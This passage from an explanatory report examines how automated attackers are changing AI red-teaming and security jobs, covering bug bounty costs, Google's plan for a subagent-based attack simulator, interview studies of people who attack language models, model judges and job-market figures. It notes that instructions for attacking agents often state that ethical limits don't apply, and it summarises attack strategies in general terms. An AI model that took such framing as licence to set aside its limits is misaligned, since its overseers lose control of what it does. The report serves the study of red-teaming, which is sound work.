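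At GitHub's bounty rates, a newcomer who spends $1,000 a month on models has to find four low-severity flaws a month, or one medium-severity flaw every two months, to break even. An invited researcher with the same spending needs only one low-severity flaw a month. The newcomer is also more likely to find a flaw that somebody else has already reported, because easy flaws attract the most competition.

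These costs could fall. Daniel Fabian, Google's head of red teams, predicted in August 2026 that open-weight models would match the hacking abilities of that month's leading models within six to twelve months (*The Evolving Role of the Red Team*). Hunters could then choose from more suppliers or run a model themselves. Prices could also rise. Aaron Sant Miller of the consultancy Booz Allen told SecurityWeek that model developers were keeping prices artificially low, and that companies that had brought the search in-house might return to outside hunters if prices went up.

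Barriers to entry matter because bug bounties are a common way for young people to start in security. Just over half of the hunters on the platform Bugcrowd are aged 18 to 24, according to company figures reported by IT Brew, and people under 18 are one of its fastest-growing groups. A record of valid reports is a fairer test of skill than a degree or an employer's name. But if AI has already found most of the easy flaws, beginners will have trouble building that record. Beane saw a similar problem among trainee surgeons.

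The strongest claims that people will remain essential come from companies that sell access to human testers. Bugcrowd's chief executive, Dave Gerry, told Computing that AI would never replace human creativity. That same spring, Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled within three weeks, mostly because of false or poor reports. Sprague's article calls hunters indispensable, and HackerOne has a commercial interest in customers believing that. Neither Gerry nor the article gives evidence that would settle the matter, such as a list of serious flaws that people found after the best AI systems had searched the same software.

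Sprague has a good argument about independence. If everyone searches with the same few models, they are likely to miss the same flaws, whereas thousands of people start from different ideas. The professionals in the ARTEMIS trial found largely different vulnerabilities, and the four services that Zhou and colleagues tested failed in many of the same places. These results support keeping a varied group of searchers, but they don't show how many must be human, since companies could also get variety from different models and methods.

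The platforms' comments on AI red-teaming are more relevant to contestants. Sprague told SecurityWeek that research on prompt injection and similar attacks was paying more than ever because very few people could do it well. Gerry told IT Brew that young hunters were particularly good at it. If many young people are learning the skill, the high pay may not last, even without competition from automated attackers.

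### Google's plan to build an attacker piece by piece

Salaried testers have more control over how they automate their work. Fabian proposes that red teams build an agent that imitates the attackers their organisations will face. Google's team has traditionally run its exercises by hand, but intruders are starting to use agents that can finish an attack before a human defender has read the first alert. Fabian therefore thinks defenders need to practise against agents too.

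The team could build the automated attacker in stages. In one exercise, testers might automate only the reconnaissance, in which an attacker maps the network, and in the next, the first break-in or the spread from one computer to others. Each piece would become a reusable "subagent", and a coordinating program would eventually join the subagents. Fabian expects that a handful of exercises would produce a system that can simulate an entire attack and improves with each further exercise.

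While building the agent, testers need both their old skills and new ones. Someone who has never spread through a network by hand would have trouble telling whether a subagent was doing it realistically. The agent would also be a poor substitute for some human attackers. Fabian expects intruders with a carefully chosen target to be reluctant to trust unpredictable agents, which might draw attention and lose them access they had worked hard to get. Testers who imitate those intruders may keep more of their manual work.

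Fabian's proposal, published in August 2026, gives no results or staffing figures. Once the pieces are joined, routine exercises would need much less human work. The work that remains would depend largely on how often attackers change their methods and the organisation changes its systems, because either change could require a new subagent.

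## Interviews and studies of red-teamers at work

Fabian's plan depends on testers being able to describe their work well enough to turn it into software. People who attack language models have often found that difficult.

### How people find attacks

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, interviewed 28 people who had shared attacks on language models online. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, when hardly any companies had formal teams for this work. The participants included research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. After the first interview, the researchers began asking people to attack a model live and think aloud, hoping to uncover knowledge that people use but cannot explain.

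The participants did not agree on a name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red-teaming, while others preferred alchemy or spellcasting. One said it felt like "hacking at something with a machete". The researchers sorted what people did into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. So people may feel they are working by intuition even when somebody else can describe their method. A developer can then put a list of those techniques into an automated attacker's instructions.

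Many participants got ideas from one another. One who had published a collection of attacks stressed that other people had invented them. Inie and colleagues therefore call red-teaming a team effort, even among people who have no formal team and do it mainly out of curiosity and for fun. A company that replaces public attackers with its own automated one may save on prizes but lose some of this exchange of ideas.

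Inie and colleagues define red-teaming as manual work because they chose to study people who write prompts by hand, so the definition isn't evidence that machines can't do the job. They recruited the most active people in online discussions and asked them to suggest others. Of the twelve people they approached who weren't men, only four agreed to take part. The study describes how a small group of enthusiasts worked before most of today's automated attackers existed, and it can't show how common or successful each method was.

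### What employers do with the results

Professional red-teamers also have to deal with managers. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, including company staff, outsourced testers, product managers and university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience.

Eleven participants described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. A serious finding at that point means expensive changes and a delay. One outsourced tester recalled the boss hinting, on the fifth day of a test, that the defenders needed to win. Another described a team that got into the back end of a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. The company's leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

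An automated attacker might have found that flaw sooner, but its report would have gone to the same leaders. Automation could still help indirectly by making it practical to search every week during development, so the team can report a flaw while it's still easy to fix.

Some employers wanted only to satisfy regulators. One outside expert wrote prompts to test whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four to five thousand sensitive terms, from a list compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second-worst in its industry at AI safety, because regulators would probably go after the worst. Employers with that attitude have little reason to pay for human ingenuity, and software can easily check for listed terms.

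A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for the flaws the training suggests, which makes them less creative. Knowing the system can also help, though, as it did when Anthropic's researchers found a role-play attack their crowdworkers had missed.

Most of the red-teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them, calling them inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One had success using ChatGPT to rewrite a single piece of misinformation in many ways. The team adopted the method and, according to this tester, began to lead exercises that the larger defending team had previously dominated. These interviews predate GPT-Red, so the complaints are weak evidence about the best current attackers. The accounts of managers who don't want bad news are probably less out of date, although 17 interviews can't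 show how common such managers are.

### Who decides what counts as harm

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue that red-teaming is a social problem as well as a technical one. The essay, by four researchers at Microsoft, draws on their earlier work and presents no new data. Its strongest claim is that deciding what counts as harm requires a judgment about values and context. Someone has to decide which outputs are harmful, to whom, and in what circumstances before anyone can search for them. AI companies mostly make these decisions internally.

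Social media companies did the same in their early years. Their staff often removed whatever made them feel bad, and they underestimated the harm that women and minorities faced on their sites. Gillespie and colleagues expect red teams to repeat the mistake if they draw on an equally narrow group. They also doubt that anyone could ever fully automate judgments about topics where public opinion is divided and changes.

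*Going PLACES* (2026) describes a red-teaming program for image generators in the Global South, where organisers encouraged student testers to look for harms specific to their region. One sample prompt asked for Jawaharlal Nehru showing love and respect towards Indira Gandhi. Nehru was Gandhi's father, so a picture of the two as a couple would be offensive, but a judge who didn't know they were related might see nothing wrong with it.

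However, a current language model knows who Nehru was. This suggests the best reply to Gillespie and colleagues, which is that people can write down their criteria and have a model apply them. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20,812 responses to automated attacks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each response from 1 to 10 using a written rubric, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack. At one minute per response, a person would have needed almost nine weeks of full-time work.

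The reply shows that a person need not judge every output, but somebody still made a value judgment by choosing the rubric and the threshold of 6. A model could draft the rubric too, but whoever approved it would be making that choice. So Gillespie and colleagues can be right about values even if most of the people who now judge outputs lose that work, since a few people can approve a rubric that a model then applies a million times.

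How much human work remains depends partly on how often people must interpret the criteria for a flaw. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed a public exercise at that year's DEF CON hacker conference. The organisers counted a result as a flaw only if the model's behaviour significantly violated its model card, a document describing how the model and its safeguards should behave, rather than running an open-ended search for "harm". Participants also had to show that their input was statistically likely to cause the bad output, since a model may answer the same input differently each time.

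Even with this definition, a team of judges worked through the whole weekend and evaluated every report by hand. Software helped participants run each prompt many times, but somebody had to decide whether a violation was significant. CSET concluded that classifying failures was often still subjective and that organisations would probably need subject experts to do it. CSET doesn't say how many reports the judges read or how often they disagreed, and it mentions no model judging the same reports. The exercise is good evidence that people did a lot of judging in 2024, but it doesn't show that a model couldn't do most of it now.

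### How often human and model judges disagree

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 university students, most of them new to red-teaming, attacked an AI shopping assistant for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. In the assisted half, a model called the Detector read each finished conversation and flagged possible failures, such as unsafe advice or invented product details. The student then made the final decision.

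The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attacks (89%), but the students counted only 51 attacks (16%) as successful. They therefore didn't consider at least 224 of the flagged attacks successful. Some students complained that the Detector flagged harmless conversations, while others said it caught failures they would have missed.

Other figures from the same study seem to show that the students and the Detector agreed closely. In the flagged attacks, they chose the same category of failure 96% of the time and the same severity rating 81% of the time. Park and colleagues don't explain how this agreement fits with the low number of successes. Students may have left the suggested labels in place even when they decided the attack failed. They also saw the Detector's answers before giving their own, so the matches may not reflect independent judgments.

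No expert checked the conversations afterwards, so nobody knows whether the students or the Detector were right more often. The Detector also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off, and a newer model might flag fewer harmless replies.

Reflection's judge disagreed with people on fewer than one response in ten, but it only had to decide whether a model had refused a request. A judge that recognises refusals may still be poor at recognising bad shopping advice, so a developer should check its judge separately for each kind of failure. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026), a research workshop proposal, includes methods for aligning automated tests with human expertise among the topics the field should work on.

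### Dividing the work between people and AI

Park and colleagues planned how their system would divide work between people and AI during four months of consultations with three people who test AI for online retail. They assigned some steps to AI, some to people and the rest to both.

| Step | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an attack | Suggested three at a time | 33 students sent only suggested attacks, 21 sent only their own and 17 sent both |
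| Reading the reply | Nothing | Decided whether to continue |
| Judging the result | Flagged 275 of 310 attacks | Counted 51 attacks as successful |
| Reporting | Drafted reports | Submitted 150 of 160 reports unedited |
| Combining the reports | Grouped them by attack, failure and product | Four professionals reviewed the results |

With AI help, the average student's attack success rate per attempt rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and 35 had no success with or without it. The gain is hard to interpret because the students decided for themselves whether an attack had worked, and in the assisted half they did so after the Detector had given its assessment. The help may have improved their attacks, made them more willing to count an attack as successful, or both.

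With the AI's help, the average student also tried more kinds of attack, 3.3 compared with 2.5. But the students as a group had already tried every kind on the researchers' list without help, so the AI added no new kinds under that classification.

Students who didn't know where to start found the suggestions most useful. Six said the suggestions also narrowed their thinking, and one noticed that the prompts they wrote afterwards followed a similar style. If thousands of testers used the same assistant, a company might therefore get less variety than it expected. Asking testers to write a few attacks before seeing any suggestions might reduce this problem, though Park and colleagues didn't test it.

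The AI-written reports had a median length of 52 words, compared with 16 for those the students wrote alone, but students often seem to have given the AI-written ones little thought. One said of working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". A person nominally approved every report, nearly always without changing it. Some of the drafts may have been good already, and students with 12 minutes and no stake in the product had little reason to polish them. A company that counts such approvals as human oversight should still check whether its reviewers ever reject anything.

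The four professionals who reviewed the results worried about the AI tools as well as the shopping assistant. They wanted to know when the attack suggestions had last been updated, and whether they could replay a successful attack after a fix. "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents," one said. This describes one person's work in online retail, but it matches what Fabian expects of security teams at Google.

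### Instructions for people and for agents

Managing an automated attacker includes telling it what to look for. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, to see how their instructions differed. Instructions for people usually begin with a goal. They may suggest topics or strategies, and they often list things the red-teamer must not do. Instructions for AI agents usually begin by assigning a role, such as an expert red-teaming assistant. They often state that ethical limits don't apply and specify the agent's output format.

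Human red-teamers often get written limits, while an attacking agent may be told to ignore the limits it learned in training. Whoever runs the agent has to enforce any remaining limits another way, as OpenAI did with automatic checks that reject invalid attacks.

Feffer and colleagues then measured how much the wording of the instructions matters. They took instructions from five real red-teaming exercises for people and had a model rewrite each one nine ways, to name each of three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. The same automated attacker, using the same method, wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions, and the researchers tried every attack on five models, for 22,500 attempts in all.

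Attacks succeeded in 21.7% of attempts when the instructions included worked examples and in 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%, compared with 18.7%), possibly because a formal definition makes a model more likely to refuse. These differences may have other causes, since each of the five original texts either had examples or didn't, and the texts differed in many other ways. The researchers had better control over the kind of harm. Changing it shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31).

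If a developer reports a low success rate without publishing its instructions, readers can't tell whether the model was robust or the instructions were poor. Writing these instructions is a small but influential job for people, because one person's wording affects every attack that follows. No people carried out the attacks in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether human red-teamers would respond similarly to the same changes.

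### Distressing material and the case for automation

Red-teamers who test for violence, sexual abuse or hate speech have to look at a lot of it. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, accept that automation could reduce this exposure, but worry that it could also weaken red-teamers' skills and control over their work, much as Bainbridge feared for plant operators.

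The evidence that red-teaming harms red-teamers' mental health is mostly indirect. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that psychological research on red-teamers is limited. Researchers know much more about content moderators, who review what people post online. Earlier research cited in the paper found that moderators who review child sexual abuse material can have symptoms resembling post-traumatic stress disorder, at levels comparable to those of emergency responders.

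*I've Seen Enough* (2025) measured mental health in an international group of moderators and in an American group, which it compared with people in technical support and data labelling. Trained assessors also conducted clinical interviews with the Americans. The study suggests that moderation may put some workers at greater risk of mental health problems, but it doesn't show that the job causes them. It also suggests that a similar risk could arise in red-teaming, which it didn't study.

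Red-teamers may face an additional strain because they have to invent harmful material as well as look at it. Gillespie and colleagues describe testers who play a harasser or a sex trafficker and plan what that person would do. This can lead to "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own moral code. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) makes a similar argument and looks for safeguards in other jobs that demand emotional involvement, including acting, therapy and conflict photography.

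The most direct accounts come from Ren and colleagues' interviews with 17 participants. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support, so co-workers looked after one another or kept quiet. One woman said that a male colleague had resigned after AI-generated pornography affected his sex life, and that managers gradually gave this work to women. According to Ren and colleagues, managers considered women less likely to quit. These accounts describe a harm that a count of successful attacks would not show, but only two participants were women, so the interviews can't establish how often this happens.

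Employers can take some precautions without automating anything. The organisers of the program in *Going PLACES* warned students about distressing images and gave them a list of places to get psychological help. Crowdworkers often get less protection, and *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports that crowdwork platforms have few built-in ways to help workers anticipate or avoid upsetting tasks. Offering help may not be enough. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who conclude that an event was safe because nobody used the on-call therapists. They argue that people may avoid the therapists because of stigma or fear for their jobs.

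Automation reduces how much material people have to see, but it can make the remaining work worse. Suppose a tester reads 100 outputs a day and ten are disturbing. If an automated attacker takes over the search and sends the tester only its 100 most harmful results each day, the tester may see ten times as many disturbing outputs. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar problem in content moderation, where companies automated to save money and then expected moderators to work faster without more support. Many moderators left, and some sued.

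Gillespie and colleagues add that automation can hide the people who remain, which makes it easier for a company to cut spending on their welfare. One of Ren and colleagues' participants described labelling harmful content to train the automated tools meant to protect red-teamers from it. Some exposure continues after the tools are finished. In Feffer and colleagues' experiment, models wrote and judged the attacks, but the researchers still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed a selection of the results.

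These are good reasons to keep counting the people involved, but not to keep the search manual. It would be hard to justify asking someone to spend weeks inventing abuse for the sake of their skills if a machine can find the same failures. The essays by Zhang and Gillespie share two authors, Jina Suh and Mary Gray, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between separate groups would be. Zhang and colleagues reject the choice between fully automated and fully manual work. They suggest tools that generate variations on an expert's prompt, introduce trainees to disturbing material gradually, or turn realistic images into drawings so a reviewer can identify the harm without seeing it in full detail.

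## Surveys and job figures on red-teaming careers

No official statistics cover AI red-teamers, so it's hard to tell how many people do this work or whether automated attackers have reduced their number. The available substitutes are job advertisements for penetration testers, sales figures for companies that test other companies' security, and employment data on information security analysts, who mostly defend computer networks. People who attack models in contests or for hourly pay hardly show up in any of these sources.

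### Official figures for security analysts

The United States had about 192,900 information security analysts in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*. The Bureau projects 233,400 by 2035, a rise of 21%, compared with 3% for all occupations. Median pay was $129,180 in May 2025. A tenth of analysts earned less than $75,090 and a tenth more than $199,850.

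The Bureau also expects about 14,100 openings a year, but growth in the occupation accounts for only about 4,000 of them. Most of the rest arise because people retire or change occupation. An employer that automates the work of someone who leaves could keep the post empty without dismissing anyone.

A year earlier, the Bureau projected 29% growth, from 182,800 analysts in 2024 to 234,900 in 2034, according to O*NET OnLine's *Texas Employment Trends*. The new rate is much lower mostly because the starting point is higher. Growth from 192,900 to the old projection of 234,900 would be only about 22%. The Bureau also now expects slightly fewer analysts in 2035 than it had expected for 2034.

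This is weak evidence about people who attack systems for a living. Checking for vulnerabilities is one of eight typical duties on the Bureau's list, which also includes monitoring networks and maintaining firewalls, and there is no separate figure for penetration testers. The pay data leave out the self-employed, and therefore most bug bounty hunters. The Bureau treats AI as a source of demand for analysts, because new technology needs protecting, but doesn't discuss how much of their work AI might do.

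### Advertisements for penetration testers

Job advertisements distinguish more finely between roles. The recruitment company CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counts 235,786 American security ads in the first nine months of 2026. That is 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025, an unusually busy year, but less than 4% below the 2024 total.

Nearly 11,000 of the ads were for what CyberSN calls "offense", which includes penetration testers, red-teamers and application security engineers. They made up 4.6% of all security ads, the same share as in 2023. If automation had hurt testers more than other security staff over those three years, that share should have fallen.

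The most recent quarter looks worse for them. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, ads for penetration testers fell by 26.6% and ads for red-teamers by 12.4%. Among roles with at least 300 ads, only security directors had a larger drop than penetration testers. Ads for application security engineers, who help secure a company's own software, rose by 9.9%. These changes would fit a shift from finding flaws to fixing them, but one quarter is weak evidence, and advertising is seasonal. The busiest month is typically 22% above the yearly average and the quietest 26% below it.

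A fall in job ads also doesn't necessarily mean there are fewer jobs. Employers may need fewer people, or fewer people may be leaving, as tends to happen when hiring is weak. CyberSN's figure for red-teamers doesn't separate people who attack AI models from people who attack networks. Still, the overall fall is more believable because it was reported by a recruiter, which has little to gain from announcing that hiring is down.

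### A testing company's sales

If customers were replacing human testers with software, testing companies' revenue should fall. NCC Group, a London-listed security company, sells penetration testing through its Technical Assurance division, which also does cloud security, hardware testing and other work. The division's revenue fell by 16.3% to £88.4 million in the year to September 2025, according to NCC Group's *Annual report and accounts for the year ended 30 September 2025*.

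The decline then stopped. NCC Group's *Unaudited interim results for the period ended 31 March 2026* (2026) show six-month revenue of £45.0 million for the division, up from £42.8 million in the previous half-year but slightly below the £45.6 million of a year earlier. British customers bought more testing, while large technology companies in North America bought less. NCC mentions clients' changing priorities and economic uncertainty. It doesn't give automation as a reason, though those technology companies are the best placed to build their own automated attackers.

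Jobs could still fall while revenue holds steady, because a company that automates part of each test can sell the same amount of testing with fewer people. NCC also has a delivery centre in Manila, which it credits with raising the share of time its testers and consultants spend on paid work from 70.4% to 76.0%. Offshoring might therefore reduce the work available to testers in Manchester before automation does.

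NCC Group expects automation to make testing, analysis and reporting more efficient. It argues that organisations are now limited by how quickly they can sort and fix what the tests find. The maintainers of curl ran into the same limit. NCC calls itself "people-powered", so it has an interest in saying that clients will still need its experts. Its list of business risks includes technology making its services obsolete.

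NCC Group's total security revenue for the year to September 2026 was about £235 million, up 3.7%, according to its *FY26 trading update and new CEO appointed*. The update has no separate figure for testing. NCC will publish its full results on December 10.

### Are entry-level jobs disappearing?

The claim that AI is eliminating entry-level security jobs comes mostly from surveys, and companies that sell to security teams pay for most of them. Barracuda, which sells security products, asked managers, "Has your security head count been impacted at all by AI?" *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the worldwide results, and *AI is killing off entry-level cybersecurity jobs* (Information Age, 2026) reports the Australian results. ISC2, a professional body that sells certifications, surveyed people who use AI in security work (ISC2,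 2026). It also runs a much larger annual study, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (ISC2, 2025). The SANS Institute, a training company, asked about changes to teams (SANS Institute, 2026).

| Survey | Who answered | Main result on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| ISC2, July and August 2025 | 16,029 security staff and managers | 39% reported hiring freezes and 24% layoffs in the past year |
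| SANS Institute, 2026 | More than 900 people | 74% of teams were changing their size or roles because of AI |
| ISC2, May 2026 | 856 professionals who use AI at work | 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level posts, 12% that it had increased it |
| Barracuda, 2026 | 2,000 IT and security decision-makers in 16 countries | 56% reported cuts linked to AI, split evenly between entry-level and higher posts |

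The two 56% figures measure different things. Barracuda's respondents described cuts at their own organisations, while ISC2's gave an opinion about how many beginners employers need. In the ISC2 survey, 53% also said AI was creating new types of entry-level role, so at least 9% must believe that AI is both reducing the need for beginners and creating new roles for them. The ISC2 survey was for people using AI in their current roles, so people who had already lost their jobs probably didn't take part.

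None of these surveys shows how many jobs have been lost. Barracuda's "at all" counts a company that left one vacancy unfilled the same as one that dismissed half its team. SANS's 74% includes teams that only reorganised. Managers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A year before Barracuda published its results, 36% of respondents to ISC2's annual study reported budget cuts, and lack of money was one of the main reasons they gave for staff shortages.

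The evidence that beginners are losing work is strongest in defence. In teams whose roles were changing, SANS found the most reductions among analysts who watch for attacks, followed by threat intelligence analysts and incident responders. Junior analysts spend much of their time sorting alerts, and the security company Arctic Wolf says that AI agents now resolve 60% of its customers' investigations on their own, according to Information Age. Red-teaming is a much smaller field, so it has far fewer entry-level posts to lose. CyberSN's figures imply roughly 1,100 entry-level "offense" ads in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about 7,100 in defence. But entry-level posts made up a larger share of the "offense" ads (10.4%) than of the defence ads (7.3%).

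Experienced staff don't seem safe either. Barracuda's respondents reported cuts to senior posts as often as to junior ones. In Australia, 45% reported entry-level cuts and 33% senior ones, but only 200 Australians took part, so each figure could easily be off by seven points. Coker's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026) reports that job ads fell especially sharply for leadership posts such as director and chief information security officer. AI probably didn't cause this drop, because few companies would let a model run their security department. A hiring freeze seems likelier.

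SANS's chief executive and chief AI officer said AI is mostly reducing entry-level jobs but affects every role, according to SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026). *Cisco Report Shows How AI Agents Are Changing Cybersecurity Jobs* (Underhill, 2026) describes research by Cisco, another seller of security products, on how agents are changing security roles and skills.

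The ISC2 survey also bears on Beane's worry that beginners are losing practice. In the survey, 37% of respondents said AI had reduced hands-on learning at their workplace, and 36% said it hadn't. Nearly two-thirds were spending more time checking AI's output than a year before. About 35% were doing less hands-on work and 32% were doing more, so it hadn't clearly declined. These figures cover the whole profession, and most of its members are past the stage at which they would need the practice.

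### How a sponsor can colour the result

A survey's sponsor can get a convenient result without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions and the headline. SANS Institute, which sells courses, published one example. *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) says the real crisis is a lack of skills rather than of people. ISC2 has reached a similar view and in 2025 stopped estimating how many more security workers the world needs. Both may be right, but they benefit more from a finding that teams need training than from a finding that teams need higher salaries.

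Barracuda's survey found that almost all respondents had gaps in their skills. The company recommends combining automation with human expertise, which suits its business because it sells automated tools to people who will stay in charge of them.

Fewer than one in ten security professionals trust AI testing tools to find vulnerabilities, and more than three-quarters say their AI scanners have missed critical flaws, according to a survey reported in Fadilpašić (2026), *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools*. The article adds that "elite human expertise remains foundational", a claim that suits companies selling human testing. Missed flaws are a good argument for human testers only if they would have found them, and the human reviewer in Finifter and Wagner's comparison missed flaws too. The respondents' distrust still suggests that demand for human testers will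 continue in the near future, because a manager who doesn't trust a tool will probably keep paying somebody to check it.

### Skills, pay and work by the hour

Job ads for people who attack systems increasingly mention AI. In CyberSN's data, 23.3% of "offense" ads mentioned AI or machine learning, up 4.8 percentage points in a year, while the share across all security roles fell slightly to 14.6%. Coker (2026), in *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double*, reports that the AI Workforce Consortium found a much larger increase for security jobs in general. The two counts differ partly because an ad can mention AI without requiring any skill in it. A mention could also mean that the job is to attack AI models, or just that the tester will have an AI assistant.

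Developers' accounts of their own tests give a better idea of the skills involved. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 needed little more than the ability to write prompts. By 2026, OpenAI's staff were turning ordinary tasks into scenarios and training automated attackers on them, which takes experience in machine learning. SecureBio was supplying knowledge of biology. Competition for such work may grow, since 35% of respondents to ISC2's 2025 study were teaching themselves about the risks and vulnerabilities of AI systems.

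Pay varies widely with the kind of work. Anthropic paid its freelancers $20 an hour in 2022. The median security analyst in the United States earned $62.11 an hour in 2025, and the professionals in the ARTEMIS trial received up to $200 an hour. These rates come from different years and jobs, so we can't tell from them whether pay for AI red-teaming is rising. They do suggest that someone who only writes prompts has much more to gain from learning another skill than from working longer hours.

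More of the work may also be temporary. Contract positions made up 9.7% of CyberSN's "offense" ads in 2026, nearly double their share a year earlier. Reflection bought human red-teaming by the hour through Handshake and Mercor. Hourly work suits a developer that needs many testers shortly before a release and few afterwards, but the testers risk getting fewer hours at the next release.

### Ways into the profession

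Of the security professionals in ISC2's 2025 study, 56% had started in general IT, 10% had come through a degree or other education in cybersecurity, 6% through certifications and 3% through internships or apprenticeships. Among those in their twenties, only 38% had come from IT, and 23% had taken a cybersecurity degree. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, even an "entry-level" analyst typically has a bachelor's degree and some experience in a related job.

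A certificate in AI security may become another way into the field. ISC2 (2026) began developing one in July 2026 and asked for volunteers to help. In *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*, Poireault (2026) reports that ISC2's chief executive has also presented its new coalition as a neutral body that will map future careers in AI security.

Red-teaming contests require no qualifications. In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute held one in which contestants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models. The ten best contestants, several of whom competed under pseudonyms, won fast-tracked job interviews at both organisations and about $53,700 of the $171,800 in prize money. Another 151 people won an average of about $780 each, and the rest of the several thousand entrants won nothing.

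Automated attackers threaten this route in two ways. First, they might win the contests. The top five contestants in 2025 all finished with 924 different successes, so the organisers ranked them by speed, and a machine would have a large advantage in that tie-break. Organisers could ban automation, as the supervised programming contests in Yao's study ban AI, but a ban would be hard to enforce when people compete from home under invented names.

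The second threat is that prize money may shrink, even if no automated attacker ever enters a contest. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers helped pay for the 2025 contest, and the sponsoring labs received all the attacks, which they could use to test later models. A developer whose own automated attacker produces stronger attacks has less reason to buy them from the public. Beginners could then lose a way to get noticed, although employers would still need to find new people.

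Contests could survive by testing something else. If organisers allowed any tool, an employer would learn who builds the best automated attacker, though contestants would have to pay for model use, as bug bounty hunters do. In 2025, Gray Swan gave prizes for finding harmless requests that the models wrongly refused, and for successes by first-time contestants. An organiser could also ask entrants what might go wrong with an unfamiliar application. The answers would be harder to score, but the winners would have shown that they can choose a threat and build a scenario, which ranking high on the 2025 leaderboard didn't require.
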